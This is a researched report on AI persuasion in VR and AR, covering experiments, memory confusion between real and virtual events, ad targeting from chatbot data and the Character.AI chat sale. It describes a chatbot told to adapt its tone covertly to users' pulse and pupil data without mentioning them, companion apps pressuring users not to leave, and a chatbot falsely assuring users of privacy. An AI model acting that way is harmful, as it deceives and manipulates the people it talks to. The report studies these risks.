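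Health persuasion might be a closer guide to selling, since it asks people to do something. In *Does VR take it all?*, a conference paper covering 28 experiments, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from evidence that VR persuades people more than flat screens do and makes them feel more immersed. They ask whether the immersion explains the persuasion. Individual studies of behaviour have had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one in which an immersive character made people feel more present but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. In another study they cite, VR experiences about using up natural resources changed people's later behaviour in the physical world.

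In most of this research, every participant sees the same prepared experience, so the results indicate what an immersive display adds to a fixed scene. Researchers can't predict how persuasive a virtual salesperson would be by adding this effect to that of an AI conversation, because a striking scene might support an argument or distract people from it.

### Conversation inside a headset

An LLM can already hold a free-form conversation with someone in VR. For *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues built a virtual shop, hotel and museum with nine characters who answered whatever people said to them. Software transcribed each remark, an LLM wrote a reply and a synthetic voice spoke it.

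The system took about 1.5 seconds to respond, whereas people in conversation usually take less than one. The researchers then added delays to see how long a wait users would accept. Delays made the characters seem worse, especially beyond four seconds. A thinking gesture with a "hmm" made the wait feel shorter, but a loading icon with a sound did not help. An AI persuader that reasoned at length before each reply would therefore lose some appeal or have to act as though it were thinking.

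In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), 21 people in VR each used an LLM assistant twice, once as a chat window and once as an avatar. The assistant's task was to explain what apps do with personal data, so the study concerns assistance, not persuasion.

*Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) concerns persuasion by a virtual dog. The researchers used a Meta Quest 3 headset to place the dog on the floor of a real room, where it turned its body and attention towards a real rubbish bin. A chatbot on a screen can mention the bin but can't walk over to it. A virtual salesperson could use its body in a similar way to the dog, leading a customer to one car and standing in front of another.

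Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2005 experiment by Bailenson and Yee in which a character in an immersive virtual environment became more persuasive by copying people's gestures without their noticing. To do this, the software needs only a record of the user's movements, which every headset collects. Copying someone's gestures gives them no reason to agree, so it is closer to manipulation than anything the speaking whale did.

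### A chatbot with access to pulse and pupils

Rosenberg's loop depends on a persuader that adjusts to the body's reactions. Wei, Qu and colleagues tested a simple version of this in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university in Adelaide and gave them a VR headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils.

Participants rated 20 statements about everyday issues, such as AI ethics and the cost of living, on a scale from 1 to 7, and each picked four on which they had a clear opinion. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their views in messages of no more than two sentences. After each conversation, they rated the statement again and said how persuasive the chatbot had been, also from 1 to 7.

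In two of the four conversations, one before participants learned about the sensing and one after, the chatbot received sensor data after each of the participant's replies. The data showed how much the person's pulse and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message appeared, along with their averages at rest. The chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state from these figures, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor the instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell the conversations apart by the equipment.

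Each participant had one conversation with the signals and one without them before learning about the sensing. The chatbot's average persuasiveness rating was 2.33 without the signals and 3.75 with them, a rise of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). The higher rating is still slightly below the middle of the scale, so participants went from finding the chatbot unpersuasive to finding it moderately persuasive.

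Opinions also moved more with sensing. Wei and colleagues analysed 93 of the 96 conversations, leaving out three in which the participant started out neutral. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). Such movement was therefore about twice as common with sensing, although the odds ratio is 3.2. In six conversations of each kind, people moved further away from the chatbot's view. On average, opinions shifted 0.57 points more with sensing on the seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

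That would be a large effect. The scale has six steps from end to end, so 0.57 is equivalent to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the *Science* study, tailoring messages to what people had said about themselves added 0.43 points, and the whole conversation shifted opinion by 8.5. Pulse and pupil size might add more persuasive power than all the other information an AI has about a person, but the small sample is a more likely explanation for the size of the estimate. With only 24 participants, an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so the significant results of small studies tend to be exaggerated. The interval includes effects as small as one point on the 0 to 100 scale.

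### Signals or instructions

The experiment doesn't show whether the signals themselves had any effect, because the researchers introduced the data and the instruction to adapt together, and either could have produced the result.

In a preliminary test, four researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo's replies without knowing whether the model had been given the data, the instruction, both or neither. They noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the data and 7.1% when it had neither.

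But this doesn't show that the data contained useful information. A model told to infer someone's mood from a set of numbers will probably infer one from any numbers. There is also good reason to doubt these numbers, because pulse and pupil size each have many causes. The researchers supplied only how much each had varied over a period that included the participant's spoken reply, and talking can change a person's pulse whatever they feel about the argument.

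A control group with false signals would settle whether the benefit comes from the sensor readings or from the instruction to vary tone. The model would receive the same instruction with readings from another person, or from the same participant in a different conversation. If it persuaded people equally well, the benefit would come from the instruction, and a seller could get it without sensors.

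Such a test could detect the contribution of real signals to the ratings with about 50 people, if those signals accounted for half of the 1.42-point rise. This estimate uses Lehr's rule and the standard deviation of the differences between participants' two ratings, which was about 1.8. The 16 in Lehr's rule drops to 8 when each person tries both versions, because chance affects one set of differences instead of two separate groups.

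Another possible cause is that the chatbot asked fewer questions with sensing on. In the transcripts, 68% of its replies in the average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. The replies were about equally long and limited to two sentences, so asking fewer questions left more room for claims, which were associated with persuasion in the policy experiments. Wei and colleagues don't know whether this change of style affected the ratings. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, which adds some noise to every comparison.

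### Telling people about the sensing

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants then had two more conversations, one with sensing and one without, in varying order. They believed the chatbot was receiving their signals in both.

The persuasiveness ratings dropped after the second conversation. The averages for the four conversations, adjusted for sensing, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. The advantage of sensing also shrank, from 1.42 points to 0.33 (interval −0.11 to 0.78). There was no matching drop in how far people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's side.

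If disclosure caused this pattern, it made people think less of the chatbot without making them harder to persuade. But disclosure always came halfway through the session, so its effect can't be separated from that of order. People may have been tired of arguing by then, or may have used their favourite topics first. The sudden fall between the second and third conversations counts against gradual fatigue, but the break came at the same point as the announcement and could also have caused the fall. The study also had too few participants to rule out that disclosure somewhat reduced opinion change. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start would separate the effect of disclosure from that of order.

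People who knew about the sensing still couldn't see how the chatbot used it. One participant knew that the chatbot had the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". This makes persuasion harder to resist, because a customer who knows that her glasses measure her pupils can't tell which remarks depended on those measurements.

### The untested combination

The biosignal experiment took place in a headset, but it tested the effect of sensing rather than immersion. The scene was plain, the chatbot had no body, and nobody held the same conversations without a headset. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out an avatar because people react socially to a figure with a face, which would have made the effect of the signals harder to isolate.

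| Experiment | Spoken conversation | Visible character | Headset | Biosignals | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, audio version | Yes | No | No | No | Change of opinion |
| Albrecht and colleagues | In two of three versions | Animated face in one version | No | No | Connection to one's future self |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Yes, except the chatbot | Still picture | No | No | Hypothetical product choices |
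| Maslych and colleagues | Yes | Animated figure | Yes | No | Quality of the conversation |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ratings and change of opinion |

None of these experiments combines a frontier model, live sensing, an avatar and a headset. Wei and colleagues come closest, but they used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. A newer model might make better use of the signals, or it might already be so persuasive that they add little. The second possibility has a precedent in the *Science* study, where the reward model helped the leading commercial models much less than it helped open-source ones.

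## Telling synthetic people, scenes and memories from real ones

The talking pictures and headset characters in those experiments didn't need to pass for human to persuade people. But the persuasion in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example works only if the man believes the couple at the next table are real customers, or later remembers them as real.

Three things can go wrong when a man overhears a virtual couple praising their car. He may mistake them for real people at the time. He may know they are virtual and still react to them as people, for instance by looking away when they catch him staring. Or he may know they are virtual at the time but remember, two weeks later, that he once overheard two satisfied owners of the car. Memory researchers call this source confusion. A glowing outline around the couple would keep him from mistaking them for real people, but it might not change his reaction.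 It would protect his memory only if he remembered the outline as well as the conversation.

### How the brain places a sensation in the world

Rosenberg explains convincing AR through distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to an object in the world instead of to the part of the body that felt it. When a hiker plants her walking stick in mud, the nerves that fire are in her arm. But she feels soft ground a step ahead rather than a limp stick, so she adjusts her stride before her foot lands.

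The process sometimes goes wrong. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels his parked car roll forward when only the brushes are moving, because he sees motion that his sense of balance doesn't detect. The process can also not happen at all, as when a film projected onto a wall shows people in a room but viewers don't come to believe there is a room behind the wall.

On this account, the answer depends on whether a person's actions have predictable effects on what she then senses. Suppose she puts a virtual book down on a real desk. If the book sinks into the wood, she sees something a real book wouldn't do. If the software stops the image of the book at the surface, her hand may already be lower, so what she sees conflicts with where she feels her hand to be. Engineers can mask this mismatch with a brief tap against her hand at the moment of contact, or by fixing the virtual book to a physical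 object she can hold. Shadows that fall on real surfaces and sounds that match the room's acoustics also help.

Consistency of this kind matters more than picture quality, and it depends on timing. The 70-millisecond limit from the Air Force research applies to how far one sense lags behind another. A hand moving at one metre a second covers 7 centimetres in that time, so a virtual cup with that lag would visibly trail the fingers holding it.

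A virtual salesperson can blend into a real shop more easily than a virtual book can, because customers rarely touch the staff. The virtual couple in the coffeehouse can blend in more easily still. They only have to stay in their seats, cast shadows, disappear behind a passing waiter and sound as if their voices come from their table. But Rosenberg's evidence is about whether users accept an object as part of their surroundings, not whether they believe it is real. Someone may walk around a virtual table while knowing that it isn't there.

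### What current displays can show

Rosenberg thinks the Vision Pro and Quest 3 already meet the requirements, but Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025) write in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* that hyper-realistic AR is still technically out of reach. Virtual objects, they say, tend to have the wrong lighting, fail to pass properly behind real things and break the laws of physics. Both views may be right, because an object can stay in place well enough for people to treat it as part of the room and still look computer-generated.

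Both headsets also show the wearer her real surroundings through cameras. Real objects therefore appear with some of the display's flaws, which makes them look a little more like virtual ones.

Generating a whole scene on demand is harder than adding an object. Genie 3, a system that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a place that a user can move through. It produced 24 frames a second at a resolution of 1,280 by 720 and kept the place consistent for a few minutes. The HTC Vive Pro 2, a headset that memory researchers often use, shows each eye 2,448 by 2,448 pixels 90 times a second. For both eyes, that is about 49 times as many pixels per second as Genie 3 produced. At 24 frames a second, a new picture appears only every 42 milliseconds, which uses up more than half of the 70 milliseconds before the system does anything else.

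Newer generators have probably narrowed this gap, but a persuader may not need them. Maslych and colleagues built their virtual shop with ordinary computer graphics and used an LLM only for the talking. A system like this can already generate a salesperson's words during the conversation, but it can't generate new surroundings.

### Faces, voices and video on flat screens

People are poor at recognising AI-made faces. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort photographs of real faces from AI-made ones. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A second group, who were taught what to look for and told after each face whether they were right, reached only 59%. A third group rated the artificial faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

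Results for other media are only a little better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real media). People's average accuracy in detecting them was 55.5% (interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy was about 53% for still images, 57% for video and 62% for sound. In a 2025 study of cloned voices by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, listeners accepted a clone as the same person's voice about 80% of the time and recognised AI voices as artificial about 60% of the time.

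All of this evidence comes from flat pictures, recordings and clips, many of them made with generators that are now old. Better generators should make detection harder. A headset could make it easier, because the wearer can walk round a figure and see whether its feet touch the floor. Talking to the figure also gives the wearer clues. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI without seeing it, though it was not trying to pass for a person. The man in the coffeehouse does neither, because he only overhears the couple and has no reason to get up and inspect them.

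Researchers have also studied how people decide whether they are seeing something or imagining it. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) had about 270 people imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering noise on a screen. On the last trial, without warning, the researchers faded real stripes into the noise until they were barely visible, then asked each person whether the stripes had been real or imagined. They asked each person only once, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would have started looking for them.

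When real stripes matched the ones people were imagining, 41% said the stripes were real, compared with 25% when the real stripes ran at right angles to the imagined ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people discounted whatever they meant to imagine. In a second experiment with no real stripes, people who wrongly reported some had also imagined theirs more vividly. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived images add up to a single signal, which people judge to be real if it is strong enough.

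They also say that a strong enough virtual signal would be indistinguishable from reality. That claim goes beyond what their online experiment with faint stripes tested. A virtual salesperson seen through a headset is bright and detailed, so the customer has no doubt that she is seeing something. She has to work out what kind of thing it is, and knowing that she put on a headset can help.

### Reacting to what one knows is virtual

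Knowing that a virtual person or scene is synthetic does little to stop people from reacting to it. Slater's illusions of place and plausibility both persist despite this knowledge. He and his colleagues tested this with a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were severe electric shocks.

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had 34 volunteers give a word-memory test to a virtual woman and "shock" her at a rising voltage whenever she made a mistake. She protested more and more, and eventually demanded to stop. Twenty-three of the volunteers could see and hear her, while the other 11 communicated with her only through text. Everyone knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real, but those who saw and heard her tended to respond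 as if both were, in their reports, actions and bodily signs of stress.

Six of the 23 participants who saw her stopped before the last shock, while all 11 who didn't see her continued to the end. If seeing her had made no difference, all six would still have been in the larger group about one time in 13, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence. The participants' stress is stronger evidence. It also shows why a virtual salesperson might still influence customers when labelled as simulated. A customer who feels rude walking away while the salesperson is talking will probably feel that way even if a sign above the salesperson's head says "simulated".

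People also act as if virtual objects were real. *Confusing virtual reality with reality* describes an experiment in which 49 people met a virtual experimenter. When he invited them to sit, 20% sat down on the virtual chair without checking for a real one. He had also put a tablet in a drawer. A week later, the participants visited the real room that the virtual one depicted, and 45% expected to find a tablet in the same place.

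These participants may all have remembered what was virtual. Someone who trusts the researchers may assume that they put a real chair under the virtual one. Someone who finds the same drawer in the same room may reasonably guess that the tablet exists too. The reason wouldn't matter to a manipulator, though, because these people still carried a false belief from a simulation into a real room. Subtle changes in the virtual experimenter's interview questions also influenced participants' implicit attitudes, which researchers infer indirectly rather than by asking. Human interviewers can also sway people through wording, so that result is weaker evidence about VR.

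A related experiment examined what carries over after people take the headset off. It used haptic retargeting, in which the software shifts the image of the user's hand so that she reaches for a slightly different spot without noticing. Afterwards, people's reaches in the real world were still off by up to 7 centimetres. They also gave the virtual positions of objects when trying to recall the real ones. One of the objects was a fire extinguisher, an example of how a seemingly trivial confusion about location can matter.

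### Remembering where something came from

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for how people work out where a memory came from. People usually infer the source from the memory's qualities, quickly and mostly without noticing. A memory of swimming in the sea usually has more sensory detail than a memory of a story about swimming, and it comes to mind with less effort. The more alike two sources are, the easier they are to confuse. A VR scene surrounds the viewer and responds to her movements, so memories of it should resemble memories of real events more than memories of a film do.

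Petiot and colleagues found five studies that used headsets or AR to test whether people remember which objects were real and which were virtual. In all five, people looked at a mixture of real and virtual objects. Immediately or up to two weeks later, depending on the study, the researchers showed them those objects among new ones and asked which they had seen and whether each had been real or virtual. In the four VR studies, people named the wrong source 17% to 27% of the time.

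*The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, by Rubo, Messerli and Munsch, offers the most useful comparison because it includes an ordinary monitor. The researchers made digital copies of 30 plastic animal figurines and showed 19 people each figurine for five seconds, either as a physical model, in VR or on the monitor. Each round mixed only two of these three formats, and a memory test followed immediately.

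The AR study, *Remembering the physical as virtual*, used unfamiliar shapes. Participants looked at a monitor that had a camera behind it and showed either a 3D-printed shape or a virtual copy.

| What people had to tell apart | Wrong source |
|---|---|
| Real figurines and figurines on a monitor | 10.8% |
| Real figurines and figurines in VR | 16.6% |
| Figurines in VR and on a monitor | 25.6% |
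| Printed shapes and AR shapes, looking only | Over 40% |
| Printed shapes and AR shapes, with handling | 27% |

People confused VR with reality about 6 percentage points more often than they confused a monitor with reality, but they confused VR with the monitor most often. Their memories of VR were somewhat more lifelike than their memories of the monitor, but still more similar to those than to their memories of real objects. The size of the difference is uncertain because the pandemic cut the study short, leaving only 19 participants.

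The experiment's set-up explains much of the AR figure, which is the most alarming in the table. Printed and virtual shapes appeared through the same camera on the same screen, which removed most of the clues that separate real from virtual. The figure is therefore a poor guide to see-through glasses, but it may indicate the risk with headsets that show the real room on a display.

Handling the shapes reduced errors a good deal in that study, but Rubo and colleagues found no such benefit. Touch might help mainly when there are no visual clues, though the difference between the results could also be due to chance.

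### Guesses and confident mistakes

These error rates can include guesses as well as false memories, because the tests made people choose between two sources even when they had forgotten. Half of the guesses would have been right by luck, so if every error was a guess, people had forgotten the source of twice as many items as they got wrong. That would be about a third to a half of the objects in the VR studies and over 80% of the shapes in the AR study. Forgetting on this scale is common, but people who know they have forgotten are much harder to mislead than people who are sure they remember.

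In the figurine experiment, Rubo and colleagues found that people were generally right more often when they felt sure, but their confident answers were least reliable for figurines they had seen in VR. So at least some of the errors were not just guesses, and VR seems to produce confident errors more often than a monitor does.

More reassuringly, three of the five studies found that people remembered real objects as virtual more often than virtual objects as real. Researchers call this the "it-had-to-be-virtual" effect. This is likely because people expect memories of virtual things to be faint, so they attribute any faint memory to VR. But Rubo and colleagues found the two errors about equally common, at 15.8% for real figurines and 17.5% for those in VR.

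If the effect holds outside the laboratory, people will misremember a virtual salesperson as human less often than theory might suggest. But the same effect might lead someone who spends hours a day in AR glasses to dismiss something she really saw, such as an accident or an argument, as virtual.

*Was it Real or Virtual?* (Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory study with 29 people, which confirmed that people can confuse memories of virtual and real events when using current VR equipment. To tell the two apart, participants relied on flaws such as poor rendering and on their assumptions about what VR can do. These cues may not last. Better graphics will remove the flaws, and the assumptions will then be out of date until people learn new ones.

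### What the brain recordings add

If memories of VR left a distinctive trace in the brain, people might have a more reliable cue than bad graphics for telling them from memories of real events. A research group at Osnabrück University has looked for such a trace with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In Kisker, Soethe and colleagues (2025), *Engrams Formed in Virtual Reality Exhibit Reduced Familiarity Upon Retrieval*, 31 people saw 100 everyday objects in VR and another 100 on a large screen. They judged whether each would fit in a shoebox and didn't know that a memory test was coming. The test mixed these objects with 100 new ones.

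The group repeated the design with the memory test inside VR (Kisker, Soethe and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Context-Transfer Effects*). It then returned to testing on a screen and also asked people what they had been judging when they saw each object (Kisker, Sagehorn and Gruber, 2026, *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding*).

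| Publication | Memory test | Old objects recognised | VR or screen correctly named | VR and screen compared in the EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | On a screen | 75% | 61% | Signals linked to source memory differed |
| March 2026 | In VR | 75% | 60% | No clear difference |
| October 2026 | On a screen | 51% | 55% | No clear difference |

The first study suggested that people retrieve the two kinds of memory differently. About a second after a picture appeared, the EEG pattern suggested more recollection (recall of the circumstances) and less familiarity (a bare sense of having seen something before) for VR objects than for screen objects. The later studies weaken that claim. The October paper still describes its results as compatible with the idea, because one signal linked to recollection was statistically significant for VR objects and not for screen objects. But the claim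 depends on the direct comparison between the two, which was not significant.

Whatever the EEG contains, it didn't help participants much. They chose between two answers and were right 55% to 61% of the time. In the 2025 study, they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They did far worse than Rubo's participants, who named the wrong source for VR and monitor figurines about a quarter of the time. But Rubo's participants had been told to memorise the source and took the test straight away. A shopper is more like the people in Osnabrück, who didn't know the source would matter. The Osnabrück studies had no real objects, however, so they show how quickly people forget which display they were looking at but don't show how often people mistake VR for reality.

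The October study also found that people remembered what they had been judging, size or position, about 67% of the time on average, but remembered the medium only 55% of the time. They may have favoured "size" when unsure, which would make the first figure hard to interpret. But if people tend to remember what they did with an object longer than where they saw it, the same could be true of a sales pitch, and the man in the coffeehouse might remember that the car was reliable but forget who told him.

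### Memories of events that never happened

A false memory of an event is more serious than remembering a virtual figurine as plastic. The best-known evidence that VR can create one comes from an experiment with 55 preschool and elementary-school children. Some sat idle, some imagined themselves doing something they had never done, some watched a virtual child do it in VR, and some watched a virtual version of themselves do it. The researchers asked the children about the event beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

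Among the preschoolers, the number of false memories did not depend on which group they were in. Among the older children, those who had seen themselves in VR and those who had only imagined the event both formed more false memories than those who had sat idle. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment as showing that VR can generate false memories in preschool children. The results better support a narrower claim, that VR can mislead older children about as much as their own imagination does. Each condition had only about seven children from each age group, too few to tell whether VR or imagination has the stronger effect.

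The clearest results for adults come from flat screens. In a 2025 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same pictures again or AI-altered versions. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs had the strongest effect. People who saw these videos reported about twice as many false memories of the original pictures as people who saw the originals again, and were somewhat more confident in those false memories.

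AR can change an event as a person lives through it, whereas an edited picture changes the record later. Elise Bonnail's doctoral thesis, as summarized by Télécom Paris, groups both as "reality-altering media". A company that runs someone's glasses could do both, since it could add the couple to the coffeehouse and also keep the recording the man plays back later.

Bonnail and colleagues asked 12 specialists in memory and immersive technology what else might be possible, and collected 48 scenarios. In some, AR steers a person's attention so that she remembers one thing better than another. In others, the technology hides reminders to help her forget, or alters a VR replay of a past event so that it overwrites her memory. Of the scenarios that the groups discussed in depth, more involved good intentions than bad ones. All of the scenarios are informed guesses that nobody tested. However, Bonnail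 and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulated VR replays of people's own sports performances changed how people remembered those performances and how competent they felt.

### From objects to beliefs

That last result is about the closest the research comes to testing a belief that matters to the person who holds it. The beliefs about the expected tablet and the misplaced fire extinguisher concern where things are. The error rates from VR and AR are for animal figurines, household objects and abstract shapes, which people have no reason to care about. Those rates suggest that someone who has seen real and virtual objects side by side will later misremember which kind an object was roughly one time in five, and perhaps twice as often if she saw both kinds through the same display. No study has measured the rate for a virtual person or a conversation.

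The rate of confusion could be lower for a conversation, because people pay more attention to one than to a plastic animal. Confusion could also do more damage at the same rate. A figurine means the same thing whether it was real or virtual, but a recommendation deserves much more weight from a stranger with nothing to sell than from a paid advertisement. When the man forgets that the couple were virtual, he also forgets his reason for discounting what they said.

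To test this, researchers could have people overhear a virtual couple talking about a car in AR, with the couple plainly marked as an advertisement. Some weeks later, they could ask the participants what they know about the car, where they heard it and whether they would buy one. Petiot and colleagues have proposed an experiment that would test part of this. It would show people 30 common objects, some with a visual effect that marks them as virtual, and ask ten days later which were real. But it would use online videos instead of a headset, and the objects would not convey any message.

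## Influence by AI systems already in use

Some parts of Rosenberg's loop are already on sale, though nobody has documented a company running the whole loop on its customers. Companies, researchers and criminals have all used AI to influence people who didn't know what was happening. These cases usually show what someone tried to do, but much less often whether it worked.

### How many people each part could reach

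Chatbots reach by far the most people. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

Headsets reach far fewer people, and sales are falling. Makers shipped 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. About a quarter were glasses, nearly all of which connect to another device and serve as its screen. That leaves about 1.4 million headsets, roughly half as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports a smaller fall of 18% in the second quarter. Meta, the largest maker, has announced no new Quest headset, and Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that the company's next VR device will be a $1,300 pair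 of glasses in spring 2027.

Shipments of AI glasses are growing quickly from a small base. According to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, Omdia counted 4.2 million shipped in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, with Meta making over 80% of them. Other firms count different products and get different totals. Ubrani (2026), in *Smart Glasses Surge*, puts shipments of glasses without displays at 2.25 million in the first quarter.

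Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, found that 96% of these glasses had no display and so couldn't show the wearer anything. If that share holds for Omdia's total, makers shipped only about 170,000 AI glasses with a display in six months.

| Product | Recent reach | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 1.2 billion weekly users at OpenAI | Conversation and a long record of it | Bodily sensors and control of the surroundings |
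| AI glasses without a display | About 4 million shipped in six months | Conversation during the day, and often a camera | Any way to change what the wearer sees |
| AI glasses with a display | Perhaps 170,000 shipped in six months | Text or images in view | In most models, objects that stay fixed in the room |
| VR and mixed-reality headsets | About 1.4 million shipped in six months | Motion data and control of the scene | All-day use, and in many models eye tracking |

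Shipments are only a rough guide to use, since some devices go unused and older ones remain in service. Even so, very few people own a device that could display a virtual couple at the next table in a coffeehouse. Many more could encounter the version of the loop in Rosenberg's 2026 essay, where an assistant speaks into the wearer's ear all day and needs no display.

### What companies may do with the data

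Companies already use chatbot conversations to target advertising. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people type or say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change covers conversations through Meta's glasses. Meta excluded conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting, and at first did not apply the change in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

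OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. It matches them to the subject of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, to earlier chats. The company says that advertisers can't see the conversations and that advertisements don't affect the answers. The promise about answers matters more for persuasion, because a sponsored assistant could do the selling itself, whereas an advertisement beside an answer is similar to one beside a search result. The gap of almost 39 points in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests how much a seller could gain from having the assistant do the selling.

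Headset makers treat gaze and facial data more cautiously. Apple does not share gaze data with apps. According to Meta's privacy notices for the Quest Pro, a discontinued headset that tracked the eyes and face, the device processed the camera images itself and then deleted them. But if the user gave permission, an app could receive the resulting data about gaze and expressions, and the app maker's own policy then applied. The permission prompt was therefore the main barrier to a seller getting a customer's gaze data.

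Neither company has announced that it targets advertising by gaze or expression, but Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the *Financial Times* in 2022 that eye-tracking data could be used to learn whether people engage with an advertisement.

Voice and video from smart glasses have weaker protection. In April 2025 Meta removed the setting that let owners of its glasses opt out of having their voice recordings stored. It may keep the recordings for up to a year. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contract workers in Kenya had seen intimate scenes from wearers' homes while labelling footage to train Meta's AI.

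### The sale of Character.AI

The protection a privacy policy offers also depends on the company staying in business. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' conversations.

Conversations with Character.AI's chatbots were long and often private. According to a US Justice Department bankruptcy office filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the app had 12 million users a month, who typically used it for two hours a day. When users asked whether their chats were private, the chatbot told them "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay". But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal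 data in a sale of the business. The company had updated that policy in July, while looking for a buyer.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

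The sale of Character.AI opened with a $10 million bid from Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name, and Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that it was the investment firm Octave Advisors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the signed contract, which required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what would happen afterwards.

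The terms of the sale improved somewhat under pressure. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. On 2 December, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that the deal would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The company denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running and that adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

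Intimate records can be sold quite cheaply. The winning bid works out at about $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and that price also includes the brand, the apps and the AI models.

There is no evidence that anyone has used these chats to persuade the people who wrote them. But they would be useful for that, because a person's earlier answers predict her later ones better than a general profile does. The buyer would also control the characters. Someone who has confided in the same character for a year may not notice that it has a new owner, and would probably give its recommendations more weight than a stranger's.

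### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps already put emotional pressure on their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had an LLM play the user, chat with each app and say goodbye to it 200 times.

Five of the six apps responded to farewells with emotional manipulation, 37% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and was 26.5% for Character.AI. Some replies complained that the user was leaving so soon. Others hinted at something they would miss, such as a selfie the character had just taken, or described the character grabbing their arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently work without emotional manipulation.

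The audit counts attempts, but it can't show whether the companies designed the replies to keep people talking or the models learned this behavior from stories and role-play in their training data.

De Freitas and his co-authors measured the effects in experiments with 3,300 American adults, who talked to a chatbot the researchers controlled. People who received a manipulative reply after saying goodbye sent up to 14 times as many further messages as those who received an ordinary one. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary reply. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did, and the more coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app.

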